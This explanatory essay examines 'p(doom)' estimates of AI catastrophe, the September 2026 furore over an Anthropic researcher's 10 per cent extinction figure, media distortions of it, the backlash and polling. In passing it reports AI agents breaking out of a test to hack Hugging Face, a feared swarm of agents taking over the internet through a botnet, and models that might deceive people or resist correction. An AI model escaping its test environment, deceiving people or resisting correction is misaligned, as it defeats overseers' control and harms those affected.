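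In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. By the formula above, that would mean he considers a catastrophe 49 times as bad as the answers would be good.

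Some readers thought Aaronson had given his p(doom). In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that he hadn't, but he then estimated a chance of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He gave a similar or higher chance that it plays a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

The readers' mistake was natural, because people who ask for a p(doom) rarely ask how much risk would be acceptable. If Aaronson had said only "2 per cent", nobody would have known whether he considered that low enough. Public tables now list him at 5 to 50 per cent, depending on the definition of doom. Even 5 per cent is above his Faust parameter of 2023, but that was the risk he would accept just for the pleasure of learning the answers. He might accept a higher risk for an AI that also cured diseases.

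### Worried people who want to go ahead

Some people think AI is dangerous but fear the alternatives more. Verdon worries about concentrated power. Ball worries about tyranny, and told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was that people would lock themselves into a bad arrangement and so "bring about the world that we do not want". Aaronson gives the example of activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. He says they were sure they were saving the world, but made nuclear power so expensive that people burned more fossil fuel instead.

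Others fear that humanity will destroy itself even without AI, a possibility Shapira raised with Goertzel. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe from war, disease and everything else at 15 per cent, and thinks advanced AI would cut it to 3 per cent but add a 10 per cent risk of its own. The total risk with AI is 1 − (0.97 × 0.90), or about 13 per cent. This person has a p(doom) of 10 per cent but should still want AI, because it makes humanity slightly safer than the 15 per cent risk without it.

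The heads of AI companies are harder to understand. Public tables list Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 to 25 per cent and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, at about 10 to 20 per cent. Amodei's figure includes outcomes less bad than extinction, but it is still strange to build something you think has up to a one-in-four chance of going disastrously wrong. Tegmark concluded in the debate that such people must be comfortable with a risk of 5 per cent or more.

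They may instead think that stopping alone wouldn't help. Suppose five companies are racing, and together they create a 20 per cent risk. If the most careful one drops out, the risk rises to 21 per cent. If all five slow down together, it falls to 10 per cent. The careful company should then stay in the race and also want a law that slows everybody down. But a less careful company can tell itself the same thing, and outsiders can't easily check which company is right.

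Company leaders also have more to gain than other people. If AI goes well, they become extremely rich and famous. If it kills everyone, they lose no more than anyone else, and nobody will be left to punish them. A higher risk can therefore be worthwhile for them than for the public. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly concludes that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Jones also wonders whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse", in a note on his slides next to the one-in-three gamble that is worthwhile when γ is 1. Häggström thinks Amodei wants glory more than money.

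Amodei's recent change of position fits the argument about racing better than the idea that he doesn't mind the risk. Häggström describes Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as listing an almost overwhelming number of ways for AI to go wrong while insisting that pushing forward was the only option. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they make AI more capable. Ferguson (2026) reports in *AIpocalypse Now* that he called for common safety standards in democratic countries and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that by early December he had published a second essay, with proposals for legislation and steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. He may have privately become more worried, but the tables still show the 10 to 25 per cent recorded for him in 2025, when he favoured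 pressing on.

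## What happened when the number reached the general public in September 2026?

In September 2026, a p(doom) figure from Evan Hubinger reached millions of people who had never heard one. Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, gave the figure while backing a colleague who had just resigned. Before that month, most people who compared p(doom) figures had already heard many of them.

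### Five days in September

On the evening of 8 September, US time, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. In another post in the same thread, he said that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

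As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, the researcher who quit thought his peers saw the danger clearly and carried on because they expected a less careful competitor to overtake them if they stopped. He did not accuse his colleagues of faking their safety work.

Eighty-three minutes after Coxon's announcement, Hubinger shared the post about the end of the decade. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He wrote of that risk, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

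By 15 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views on X and Hubinger's reply had 42 million, according to the copies of the posts in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). Posts about earlier resignations had drawn far fewer views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026.

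Nobody knows exactly why this warning spread so much further. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, so the public had a recent example of AI behaving badly. Many Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity bills. Lichtenberg adds that people may have found the warning more believable simply because they kept seeing it, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views are not evidence for or against Coxon's claim.

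The Wall Street Journal covered the resignation within hours, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted to ban superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with him within a couple of hours.

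### "Personally" and "within the next decade"

Hubinger's estimate was clearer than most p(doom) figures because it specified an event (the death of all humans) and a deadline. He also distinguished his own view from his colleagues' by writing "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I" for the estimate that the chance was above 10 per cent.

Some reports kept all these qualifications. Stanciuc quoted nearly the whole post and stressed that the estimate was personal. Axios kept "could" and the decade but replaced "personally" with "in his view". Lichtenberg also kept the decade and wrote that Hubinger "personally estimates" the odds.

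Other coverage dropped some of the original wording within hours. The Fox Business headline on 9 September, McGreevy's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026), continued "within next decade" but left out "personally" and "could". The page's title for search engines and browser tabs also left out the decade, and used the phrase "senior Anthropic official admits" to introduce the risk.

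Omitting "personally" makes one man's opinion sound like a known property of AI. "Admits" makes this worse because the word is normally used for facts rather than guesses. Omitting "could" matters little, since a 10 per cent chance already means that something could happen.

Writers also described Hubinger's seniority differently. Ronacher called him "an employee", and Stanciuc called him a "serving executive". Ronacher kept the word "personal" when reporting the estimate but left out the decade. Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026) calls Hubinger the "safety chief" and, in the postscript, Coxon's boss, although Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger leads alignment research. The newsletter reports the estimate accurately near the top, but the postscript says only that the safety lead "put extinction risk above 10%", leaving out both "personally" and the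 deadline.

Some coverage also changed the deadline. On 10 September, a small news site published Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026). The headline attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon and makes the deadline about six years earlier, though the summary underneath gets both right. On 16 September, Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly but three paragraphs later described the figure as the chance that AI "will destroy us by 2030".

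The mistake is easy to make, because Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger, replying to him, wrote "within the next decade". If the yearly risk is steady, 10 per cent over ten years comes to a little over 4 per cent by the end of 2030, so "10 per cent by 2030" more than doubles the risk over that period. The exaggeration is greater if Hubinger expects most of the danger to come late in the ten years.

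Other retellings changed what the number was about. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) wrote that Hubinger feared extinction from "his company's technology", but Hubinger had said only "AI", which includes systems built by Anthropic's rivals. Scribner made the claim vaguer, reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction, which could mean as little as one chance in a billion.

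### Does a percentage pass for a measurement?

Jake Gold, a software engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, objected to the number itself in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026). Gold argues that when the public hears "10%" from Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, it assumes that an expert has worked it out from evidence. According to Gold, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks during the Covid pandemic, but Hubinger has nothing comparable and only left university in 2019. Gold does not object to warning people about AI, but wants the warnings made without "a made-up probability".

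The engineer Bryan Cantrill made a related complaint in his 13 September essay "The contagion of fear". According to Willison (2026), Cantrill recalled causing needless panic among less technical people when he was young, and warned other technologists not to do the same. He also said that when people ask how AI would kill everyone, the answers always depend on "hand-wavy extrapolation".

Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that only the speaker's reputation supports it. She said that averaging many experts' hunches doesn't help, and that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. She also noted that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have survived to observe a correct prediction.

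Hubinger presented the number as an opinion, with the words "I personally think", but some headlines removed those words, which supports Gold's view of how the public hears such a number. Axios similarly says that 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but outside it sounds like a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had said the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

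Gold's point about experience is less convincing, because more experience doesn't turn a p(doom) into a measurement. Geoffrey Hinton has far more experience, gives similar figures and also calls them guesses.

Without a percentage, readers can also take a word like "serious" to mean very different probabilities, as Scott Alexander pointed out. Leaving out the number doesn't satisfy critics either. Neither of Coxon's best-known sentences contains one, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", as Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Lorenz wanted proof of specific negligence, and Forlini wanted to know what anybody was supposed to do. A percentage would not have answered either of them, but an account of what Coxon had seen at work might have.

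The economist and columnist Tim Harford raises statistical objections, beginning with Philip Tetlock's method for making forecasters accountable, which is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait. Hubinger did the first two, but Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" if the event is everyone's death.

One answer is to forecast smaller disasters as well. Tetlock is part of a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. People will see whether the smaller disasters happen, and Harford thinks these may reveal something about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050. Hubinger's probability that everyone dies by 2036 is therefore at least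 twice their probability that about a billion people die by 2050. A good record on small disasters would not prove the AI forecasters right about extinction, but they would then have more of a forecasting record than Hubinger does.

Harford also argues that an accurate forecast can be useless. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast might not have prepared the company for laptops and game consoles. Hubinger's post has the same gap because it leaves out how AI would kill everyone and what would make that less likely. Amodei's essay, published four days later, came closer by describing a specific danger, that a swarm of agents could build a botnet. Security experts can assess that possibility without waiting ten years.

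### Was it a marketing stunt?

Many people suspected that the warnings were advertising, meant to persuade businesses that AI powerful enough to kill everyone must also be capable enough to be useful to them. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and Axios reported that commentators widely treated Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or deliberate "fear marketing". Others suspected a plan to win regulations that only a few large companies could meet, a motive Marc Andreessen had attributed to "bootleggers" in 2023.

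Coxon's warning seems unlikely to have been advertising. He wrote that it was not a marketing stunt, and he gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, according to Forlini. His case doesn't rule out a marketing motive among those who stayed at the company.

In October, Alexander replied that all these theories are "clearly false" and gave three reasons. The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried, for which he cites Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the 2024 AI Impacts survey. These show that the fear is not confined to companies with something to sell. The survey doesn't measure how many researchers agree with Hubinger, though, because its question also covered disempowerment and had no ten-year limit.

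His second reason is that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate on safety. This is strong evidence that he didn't invent the fear to sell Claude.

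Amodei's critics also cite this history. Alexander says that Amodei constantly insisted at OpenAI that its work was too dangerous to release, and takes this as a sign of sincerity. Sharp cites the best-known case, from 2019, when Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and takes it as a sign of bad judgement. Both readings can be right, since a person can be sincere and still raise false alarms.

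Alexander's third reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The Boeing comparison supports him, because few companies would try to sell aircraft by announcing that the next model might kill everyone. This argument is weaker against the theory about regulation, since rules can help a company even if its warnings put off some customers.

Alexander's evidence is about motives, but some critics' objections don't depend on them. Ronacher thinks Amodei's essay is good and shares many of his concerns, but strongly opposes the remedy. It would leave a few American companies to decide who may use powerful AI, with METR as an outside evaluator, and he says METR has close ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He would rather require companies to release their models openly. A rule can entrench Anthropic even if everyone there is sincere, so the proposal needs examining whatever Amodei's motives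 are.

### Pinker and the limits of intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker questioned whether the kind of AI that people fear makes sense as an idea. Alexander had challenged him to a public debate over his social media posts about AI. Pinker declined, saying that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, and instead set out four arguments in an open letter. Alexander answered on 6 October.

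Pinker first argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that rises from animals to people to an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, which limits what it can know.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass people. He says Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would get much better, and that each new generation of models has proved Pinker wrong. He also argues that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, psychologists have found similar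 patterns in rats and other animals, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

This is a good answer to the idea that AI will soon stop improving, but a weaker one to the point about experiments. Alexander mentions that an OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but proving a theorem doesn't require a laboratory. An AI designing a virus would have to find out whether the virus worked. Guillaume Verdon made much the same argument about nanobots in 2023.

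If Alexander is right about all of this, superintelligence is more likely, but a figure of 10 per cent doesn't follow. People could still disagree about whether a superintelligence would want to harm anyone and whether humans could stop it.

### The backlash

On 10 September Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's words "scary as hell", but said a pause was impossible because China would not join it. If there were going to be killer robots, he said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots." Cruz accepted that the danger was frightening and still wanted AI development to continue, so a lower p(doom) does not explain his disagreement with Sanders.

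President Trump dismissed the danger. By 14 September he was playing down the fears and saying that America had to beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026). Later that month, Johnston (2026) reported in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that Trump had posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House shared a post from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism". None of these statements includes a rival estimate, although anyone who calls the danger a hoax presumably puts its probability close to zero.

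Johnston, who works in AI advocacy, tried to find out who was spreading the backlash on X. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", that METR is untrustworthy, and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. These attacks concern people and policies, not whether Hubinger's 10 per cent is too high.

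All nine became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston concludes that much of the activity came from an overlapping network with ties to the AI industry and the White House. The network included Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz; the political groups Leading The Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance For The Future; and the All-In podcast. Andreessen Horowitz also funds some of the political advocacy.

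The evidence shows that people with a financial interest helped spread the criticism, but it is much weaker evidence that they coordinated it. Posts on all sides must have multiplied after a warning with more than 100 million views, and Johnston searched for accounts that attacked AI safety without mapping its supporters in the same way. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismiss the warnings as industry hype.

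Some of the criticism was about the danger itself. Sharp, who writes about technology, said that "some people are just crazy" and that the public should treat AI researchers as fringe activists. But he also gave reasons to doubt particular disasters: biological weapons are hard to make, launching nuclear missiles requires several people, and banks keep offline backups. A safety advocate could respond to each of these reasons, whereas calling people crazy or members of a cult offers no argument to respond to.

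### Did the number change public opinion?

Pollsters asked about AI extinction before and after the episode, but mostly worded their questions differently. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of respondents in a poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ended on 3 June 2026, said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

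A week after Hubinger's post, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

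The difference between 27 and 73 per cent doesn't show that fear rose, because the June question asked whether extinction was likely and the September one asked about concern. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could honestly say no to the first and yes to the second, as could Hubinger.

Results from two pollsters allow a fairer comparison over time. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent expected more harm, little changed from March, though the question did not ask about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. Concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. Because YouGov's polls were three years apart, much of the increase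 may have come before the public had heard of Hubinger.

People seem to have started paying more attention to AI. Johnston cites the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which found that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the whole previous year. But people can think about AI more without changing their estimate of the danger.

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 47 per cent wanted AI companies to slow down, and another 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But 52 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting by themselves, so Hubinger's number may have had little to do with their wish for a slower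 pace.

None of these polls can separate the effect of the number from that of other events. Within about two months, Americans had heard about the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's 10 per cent, Amodei's essay and Trump's dismissal of the danger. Researchers could isolate the number's effect by showing Hubinger's post to two randomly chosen groups, with the percentage sentence removed for one group, and asking both the same questions. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

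## Should the question be dropped, and what could replace it?

Some of the people who most dislike p(doom) expect a catastrophe themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky is near the top of public tables of p(doom) estimates, but he wishes people would stop using the number. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong post, reproduces his argument from X. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give an interviewer a figure because he had little confidence in any number he might offer, and because he thought the habit of demanding quick figures makes them seem more important than they are.

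### Yudkowsky's five reasons

Yudkowsky has five objections to p(doom). He says he spent two decades telling people to stop exchanging made-up AI arrival dates at parties, and that just as they seemed to be listening, they switched to exchanging p(doom) numbers.

Anyone deciding what to do needs to know the chance of doom under each possible course of action, but p(doom) isn't conditional on any of them. People who give the same figure may also have "wildly different models" of what will happen.

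He also thinks people may harm their own minds by forcing intuitions into numbers, so he doesn't force himself to do it. He says these figures are, at best, rough log-odds. On that scale, going from 50 to 90 per cent is as big a step as going from 90 to 98.8 per cent, because each multiplies the odds by nine.

He also complains that people demand a number from others, most of whom have never had the elementary training in calibration and prediction markets needed to give a meaningful one. Finally, he says that people use the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign". This use puts pressure on anyone still working through the factual questions, which he thinks should come long before a guess about the outcome.

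The point about training is well supported, since the public's median estimate fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million when researchers changed the format and added examples. The point about intuitions is weaker. One LessWrong reader replied that numbers let you check whether your beliefs are consistent. For example, Destiny's figures for a warning shot and for losing control, given in a debate with Liron Shapira, implied a higher risk of doom than he had acknowledged, which nobody could have noticed if he had called everything "unlikely".

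Another reader thought it would be crazy to discuss AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate, and noted that Yudkowsky has very firm opinions. The title of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is close to an estimate of 100 per cent, though unlike a bare p(doom), it states a condition.

### A badge and a target

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King (2024) urges people who worry about AI to drop the term. He describes his argument as speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter. His first objection is that the term has many meanings, so people end up arguing about different questions without noticing. One person may be arguing about whether language models can ever reach human-level AI, while the other is arguing about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

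A reader illustrated the confusion with two people who both think AI will probably take power from humans but leave them alive. One counts this as doom and says 90 per cent. The other counts only extinction, says 5 per cent, and adds that AI is worth the risk. They disagree about whether losing power to AI is acceptable, but their answers make them seem to disagree about what will happen.

King also thinks the number persuades almost nobody. Accelerationists tend to call it meaningless, and when he tries to explain subjective probability, some end up rejecting probability theory. Most listeners find it strange both to put a percentage on a one-off event and to think that AI might kill everyone, so they reject the two ideas together. He points out that people who warned about climate change and nuclear war mostly kept their estimates in academic work. He would just tell a general audience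 "It's risky". He would get people used to percentages on harmless subjects first, such as whether they will go to a party.

The events of September 2026 are weak evidence for this advice. Jacob Coxon's announcement gave no percentage and had four times as many views as Evan Hubinger's reply, which gave one. But Coxon had just resigned, and that news may explain the difference.

King also worries that some people give a high p(doom) to show that they belong, and that opponents can then treat all "doomers" as one group and dismiss them as soon as one makes a bad argument. Their views vary quite a bit. Paul Christiano thinks most people would survive in about half of AI takeovers, while Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone. One reader objected that believing AI may kill everyone sets people apart far more than using the term "p(doom)" does. That seems right, so dropping the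 term would not get rid of the "doomer" label.

People also use p(doom) to decide whom to ignore. The LessWrong commenter 1a3orn complains that people with a low or high p(doom) often say the correct response to someone at the other end is to ignore them. If both sides do this, each hears only from people who already agree with it.

Even an essay in favour of asking the question judges people by their answers. *In partial defence of p(doom)* says that someone who builds AI at a leading company and answers less than 1 per cent is probably unfamiliar with the arguments or "maybe dumb in some ways", though the writer would still sometimes talk to them. That inference is unsafe, because the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and still put the risk at 0.12 per cent.

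### Forecasting your own decision

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks probability is the wrong tool for an outcome that people can still choose. He gave his objections on Doom Debates in November 2025 and developed them on LessWrong in 2026, where he called p(doom) a dumb meme.

Stating a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose you tell your wife there is an 8 per cent chance that you will divorce within five years. She may hear that as a lack of commitment and answer 14 per cent, which makes you less confident too, and the forecasts could end the marriage. Similarly, a government that predicts its rivals will never slow down AI suggests that it won't either. Harms has also met people whose p(doom) is low because they expect humanity to see the danger and slow down. Listeners may take the low figure to mean that slowing down is unnecessary.

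Some readers replied that one person's choices barely affect the outcome, so most people can forecast it as they would the weather. That reply holds for most people but not for a president or the head of a leading AI company, and interviewers also ask them for a p(doom).

Harms would rather hear what evidence has changed someone's mind. He imagines a gloomy man who starts at odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will die out, then learns of a promising safety technique that he considers 11 times as likely in a world where humanity survives as in one where it doesn't. His odds fall to 9 to 1, which is a p(doom) of 90 per cent. Someone who started at 10 per cent and accepted the same evidence would fall to 1 per cent. If the man only says "90 per cent", he sounds alarming, although he has learned good news.

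### Is one bit enough?

Shapira offers a modest defence of the question. He grants that if nearly everyone said between 10 and 90 per cent, arguing over 30 or 70 would waste a debate. But he says more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. They dispute the idea of such a probability, or give a figure like 0.1 per cent. He thinks the answer provides only about one bit of information but is still the best place to start.

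A bit is what you learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a third of guests fall outside the range, finding out whether a guest is inside or outside it gives you about 0.92 bits, so Shapira's estimate is about right.

In *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), his debate with Harms, Shapira compared his p(doom) question to asking for the probability that the Earth is round. He mainly wants to know whether the guest is right or wrong about something important, and he takes a p(doom) below 1 per cent to mean that the guest is "not even in the same zone".

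The bit works well for Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun has put the risk below 0.01 per cent, so Hinton would have to persuade him that the danger is real before they could usefully discuss how to reduce it. The bit also separates Marc Andreessen, who puts the risk at zero, from Vitalik Buterin, who puts it at 12 per cent. Both want technology to advance faster, but only Buterin wants to be selective about which technologies to accelerate because of the danger.

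Asking only whether someone's p(doom) falls within the range works badly for Shapira's own favourite example, the debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball. Tegmark said over 90 per cent and Ball about 0.01, so both fall outside the range and give the same yes-or-no answer. An easy fix is to also ask whether people outside the range think doom is likely or unlikely, but the answer then has three possible values instead of two.

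Other pairs are harder to sort:

- Emad Mostaque, who used to run the image-generation company Stability AI, has a p(doom) of 50 per cent, the same as Shapira's. Doom Debates describes his new AI start-up, Intelligent Internet, as a plan to counter doom. Shapira's answer to the same 50 per cent is a show that warns people about AI.
- Harms said 80 to 95 per cent, and his opponent Jeremy Gillen, formerly of MIRI, said 90 to 99. They then spent the debate disagreeing about whether it would help to train AI for corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.
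- The LessWrong critic of Yudkowsky's book whose p(doom) is 2.6 per cent falls on the other side of the line from most safety advocates. Yet Harms wrote in reply that the critic "gets the most important part right".
- Liam Robins, another guest, went from about 3 to 8 per cent during his conversation with Shapira. His odds of doom had nearly tripled, but he was still below 10 per cent. The two went on to discuss AI policies that make sense at any level of p(doom).

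So this one bit of information is a good way to identify people who think the whole worry is mistaken, but it reveals little about what everyone else wants to do. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends roughly this use. If an AI developer says 80 per cent, the writer would discuss what people in that job should do. If the developer says less than 1 per cent, the writer would explain the danger. In both cases, the writer wants to ask why the developer gave that number.

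### Who is the question for?

Debating an accelerationist can be worthwhile even if they never admit to being wrong. One reader told King that debates with e/acc on Twitter are for the audience. Debaters lose status by admitting a mistake in public, but onlookers can quietly change their minds and later act as if they had always thought so. Even a refusal to give a p(doom) can be useful to onlookers, because they can judge whether the reasons for it are good.

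King agreed that onlookers matter most, but replied that they will dismiss anyone who sounds overconfident. The economist Noah Smith made a similar complaint to Shapira in March 2026. He said you can't treat policymakers as if they were in a LessWrong discussion, because doing so "anti-works."

People who choose to watch Doom Debates probably know that a p(doom) is a personal judgement, but many of those who read about Hubinger's 10 per cent did not. King also posted his argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one reader compared p(doom) to the Doomsday Clock, whose hands scientists move towards midnight when they think the world is in more danger. The reader thought the clock was effective because everyone understood it as a plea to politicians to change course and nobody mistook it for a real probability.

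Zvi Mowshowitz gave Harms the best argument for continuing to use the number in public, which is that it is catchy and gets people thinking about extinction when they would otherwise ignore it. Harms accepts that it has done some good but thinks people could find a better slogan. Harford agrees that AI needs to be discussed seriously, including how to stop it from killing everyone, but doubts that a "ritual exchange" of estimates is a good way to begin.

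### What is the least that would save us?

Yudkowsky suggests asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. "Nothing" is an acceptable answer. People who name a policy show what they want done and usually why they think it would work.

One LessWrong reader would want a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by the United States and China, if human-level AI needs far more computing power than today's models. If a training run costing less than $50 million is enough, the reader doubts that any policy would work. A p(doom) would not have shown how much the reader's choice of policy depends on the cost of training.

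Other readers found the question confusing:

- It doesn't specify who would carry out the policy. A rule for American companies is very different from a treaty, and both differ from a change of heart among the heads of twenty laboratories.
- Several weak measures might work together, and a question about one minimum policy may push people towards dramatic answers.
- No policy guarantees survival, so the answer depends on whether "prevent" means cutting the risk to 10 per cent or to 0.1. One reader suggested aiming for about the background risk of nuclear war.
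- People choose policies because of what they believe about AI, so the question still doesn't ask directly about those beliefs.

The question also assumes that extinction needs preventing, which many accelerationists deny. Andreessen could answer "nothing", and listeners would learn little more than they do from his p(doom) of zero. The question is more useful when both people see some danger. One reader described arguing fruitlessly about the value of free speech, then quickly reaching agreement after proposing specific rules for social media.

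### One number or two?

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed asking separately how likely human-level AI is and how likely catastrophe is if somebody builds it. One can ask the same two questions about superintelligence.

Two people can give the same p(doom) while disagreeing about both how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone builds a superintelligence by 2050, and an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if they do. Leo puts those chances at 80 and 5 per cent, so both have a p(doom) of 4 per cent. If a company built a superintelligence tomorrow, Priya's p(doom) would rise to 80 per cent and Leo's to 5 per cent.

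The LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's objections recommends a different split, between the risk if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques and the risk with everything taken into account. That would have helped Harms and Shapira, because Harms gave 80 to 95 per cent assuming that companies carry on as they are, while Shapira gave 50 per cent allowing for a possible pause. Shapira could agree with Harms about the danger of carrying on and still arrive at 50 per cent, if he thought a pause was as likely as not and put the risk at 90 per cent without one and 10 per cent with one.

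But developers may not build superintelligence with today's techniques, so an estimate that assumes they will may be too high. A LessWrong reader worried that others would quote it as a forecast of what will happen. Another reader, on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that splitting the number makes it more reliable, and nobody can check either part.

Longer questionnaires can show more, but few people will fill them in. In 2021 Rob Bensinger sent about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk two questions, one about the harm to humanity's future from too little safety research and the other about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. In 2023 he designed a much more detailed chart, which the LessWrong post describes as too complex for regular use.

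### What should we see first?

The Cosmos Institute essay proposes replacing p(doom) with claims that could be proved false, such as that a particular kind of training will make a model deceive people, or that models will resist correction once they reach a certain level of ability. Researchers can test these now. Adding deadlines to the claims would also let people compare forecasters' records, as they will be able to do with the AI forecasters in Philip Tetlock's Automatic AI Risks Outlook.

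A good record on such questions doesn't establish the probability of extinction. The essay compares AI with Covid, where epidemiologists put hospital figures into models and checked the results against actual deaths. No tested model connects a laboratory's findings about deception to human extinction. The essay concedes that these findings can't show how much to spend on AI safety rather than on preparing for pandemics, but argues that governments prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can fund several approaches, choose cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and decide in advance which harms would make them do more.

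Waiting for forecasts to resolve works if smaller harms come first. Irving (2026) warns in the title of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* that people may not get the evidence in time. If he is right, waiting could be a serious mistake.

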